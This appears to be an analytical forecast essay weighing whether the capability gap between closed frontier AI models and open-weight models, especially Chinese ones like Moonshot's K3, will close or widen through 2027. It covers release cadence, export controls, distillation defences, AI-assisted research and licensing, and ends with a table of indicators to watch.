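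### Why a steady lag can hide a growing difference

thezvi wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". He meant that closed models improve more in a month than they used to. The size of the difference in ability depends on both the lag and the speed of progress:

closed model's advantage = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Here ability means the length of task a model can complete, and the doubling time is how long closed models take to double that length. Suppose the best closed model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the best open-weight model is six months behind.

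| Doubling time | Open-weight model's task length | Closed model's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 hours | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 hours | 4 times |
| 1.5 months | 1 hour | 16 times |

The lag is the same in every row. If the pace of progress doubles, open-weight developers have to halve their lag just to keep the difference from growing.

Cloutier and colleagues calculate that leading closed models came out every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era, or about two closed releases, and 4.8 to 6 months in the agent era, or about three to three and a half releases. The lag therefore shrank in months but grew in releases. More frequent releases may each bring a smaller improvement, though, so this doesn't prove that the difference in ability grew.

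The evidence on how fast the frontier is advancing is mixed. Epoch AI's index shows it rising at a fairly steady 14 to 15 points a year, which would make a shorter lag a real gain for open weights. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, claims that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, though he was arguing for a slowdown.

A widening gap also matters less to buyers whose work both open-weight and closed models can do. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which takes the closed models of November 2025 as a possible standard for "good enough". Open-weight models met that standard between April and July 2026.

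### The case for closing

The main argument is that following costs less than leading. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares following to drafting in a cycle race, where the rider behind saves energy. Followers can copy the leaders' outputs and methods, and can buy the same training tasks later at a lower price. The article puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. By these rough estimates, following may cut the lag by about half.

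However, no one can take the lead by following. thezvi thinks switching from following to leading would be so difficult and expensive for China that it would take a while even if America stopped completely. The argument therefore supports a forecast of a short lag better than one of parity.

Tests that have become too easy, like METR's, also make the lag look shorter. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says benchmarks change focus every 12 to 18 months. The lag may therefore be shrinking on an old set of tests just before a new set shows a longer one.

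Chinese developers may also get more computing power. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says they can easily rent chips outside China, which makes part of the export controls pointless. An American rule on remote access to chips now targets this route. A ChinaTalk article from November, linked in the notes to Lambert's *Podcast #21* (2026), argues that the rule will slow China's AI. Whether Chinese developers' computing power grows faster than the closed companies' depends partly on how well the rule works.

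A slowdown by the closed companies would shorten the lag most directly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sarcastic account of Amodei's second essay, reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But the frontier is the best model from any company, so it can keep moving if only Anthropic waits. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) also reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic is continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

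ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would shrink the United States' lead less than people expect. If following American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold their models back six months longer, the followers lose about six months of new models to learn from. Limits on American companies' computing power would also shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, according to the article, since each further gain in ability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last.

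### The case for widening

For years, people have argued that the gap will widen because closed companies can afford much larger training runs. Interconnects is surprised that this difference in resources hasn't yet produced a growing lead. Moonshot's K3 may be part of the reason. It was the largest open-weight model so far, and thezvi thinks its size explains many of its gains. He expects it to be a while before Moonshot can make another such jump. If he's right, some of the narrowing in 2026 was a one-off.

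The most valuable work may also be moving to areas where open-weight developers have less data to learn from. In an article on the performance gap, Lambert points out that anyone can train on the code on GitHub, while data on accounting, law and healthcare is mostly private. Open-weight developers can still buy training tasks later at a discount, so this suggests a longer lag in office work rather than a permanent gap.

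AI that speeds up AI research could widen the lead by much more, because if each model helps build the next, the company with the best model improves fastest. Claude now writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI is cautious about how soon such a feedback loop will happen. In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, he says that the figures the laboratories have published aren't strong evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration. He is most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent doubles every month, but he warns that some of the increase may be work they previously did with ChatGPT. In June, Interconnects said the claim that self-improvement gives closed laboratories an unassailable advantage was overblown.

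Open-weight developers can use AI for research too. Import AI reports that Moonshot's K3 wrote a compiler for graphics processors that matched or beat two established ones on some tests. Moonshot doesn't claim to have used the compiler to train K3, so the benefit is still only a possibility. A legal limit on this use of AI would affect the leaders most. Anthropic already bars a new frontier model from helping to develop later models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work, and Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

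Withheld models make the gap harder to measure. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which could shorten the lag behind publicly available models even if its internal models pull further ahead. But the pause could slow open-weight developers later, because they can't train on the answers of unreleased models.

Defences against distillation may have a similar effect. Anthropic published a post on its defences on October 12, and OpenAI did the same on November 20. Interconnects predicts that changes to distillation won't decide the balance. ChinaTalk's much larger estimate of what followers gain covers several methods, and nobody can say how much of that gain the new defences could prevent.

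Finally, open-weight developers may stop publishing their best work. RedMonk finds that developers are waiting longer overall between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and that their reasons are shifting from safety reviews to business. Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2. Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max, and DeepSeek's new policy allows it to keep some models closed. New American releases such as Amazon's Ergo add to the supply of open-weight models, but they trail the Chinese leaders. It's also unclear whether developers' current revenue-sharing licences earn enough to pay for the next model.

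### What to watch in 2027

The arguments that the gap will widen date back to at least 2025, but general indexes have not shown a clear widening, and the trend towards parity failed the one test tied to a specific date. The best single forecast is therefore that the lag on each measure will be roughly the same in December 2027 as it is now. The observations below would be reasons to change this forecast.

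| What to watch | Would favour closing | Would favour widening |
|---|---|---|
| First open-weight model to reach 368 on the Progress Index, Claude Fable 5.2's score | By mid-January, as fast as K3.1 Pro caught up | Not before May, as slow as Ergo |
| Private tests and long tasks | Lag falls to the level on public tests | Lag grows while public scores stay close |
| The next new method from a closed laboratory | An open-weight match within three months | No match after six months |
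| Speed of the frontier on Epoch AI's index | Stays near 15 points a year, or slows | Rises well above 15, with an unchanged lag |
| Weights of the best Chinese models | Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish within weeks | One of them keeps its flagship closed |
| Size of new open-weight models | Several developers train models well beyond K3's size | K3 remains the largest |
| Money | Moonshot completes the Hong Kong share sale it told investors about in July | Developers cut back training or stop releasing |

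If Anthropic's hold on releases continues, the first row could be misleading. An open-weight model that reaches 368 in January will have caught up with a model Anthropic released in November, but it may still be far behind one that Anthropic hasn't released.
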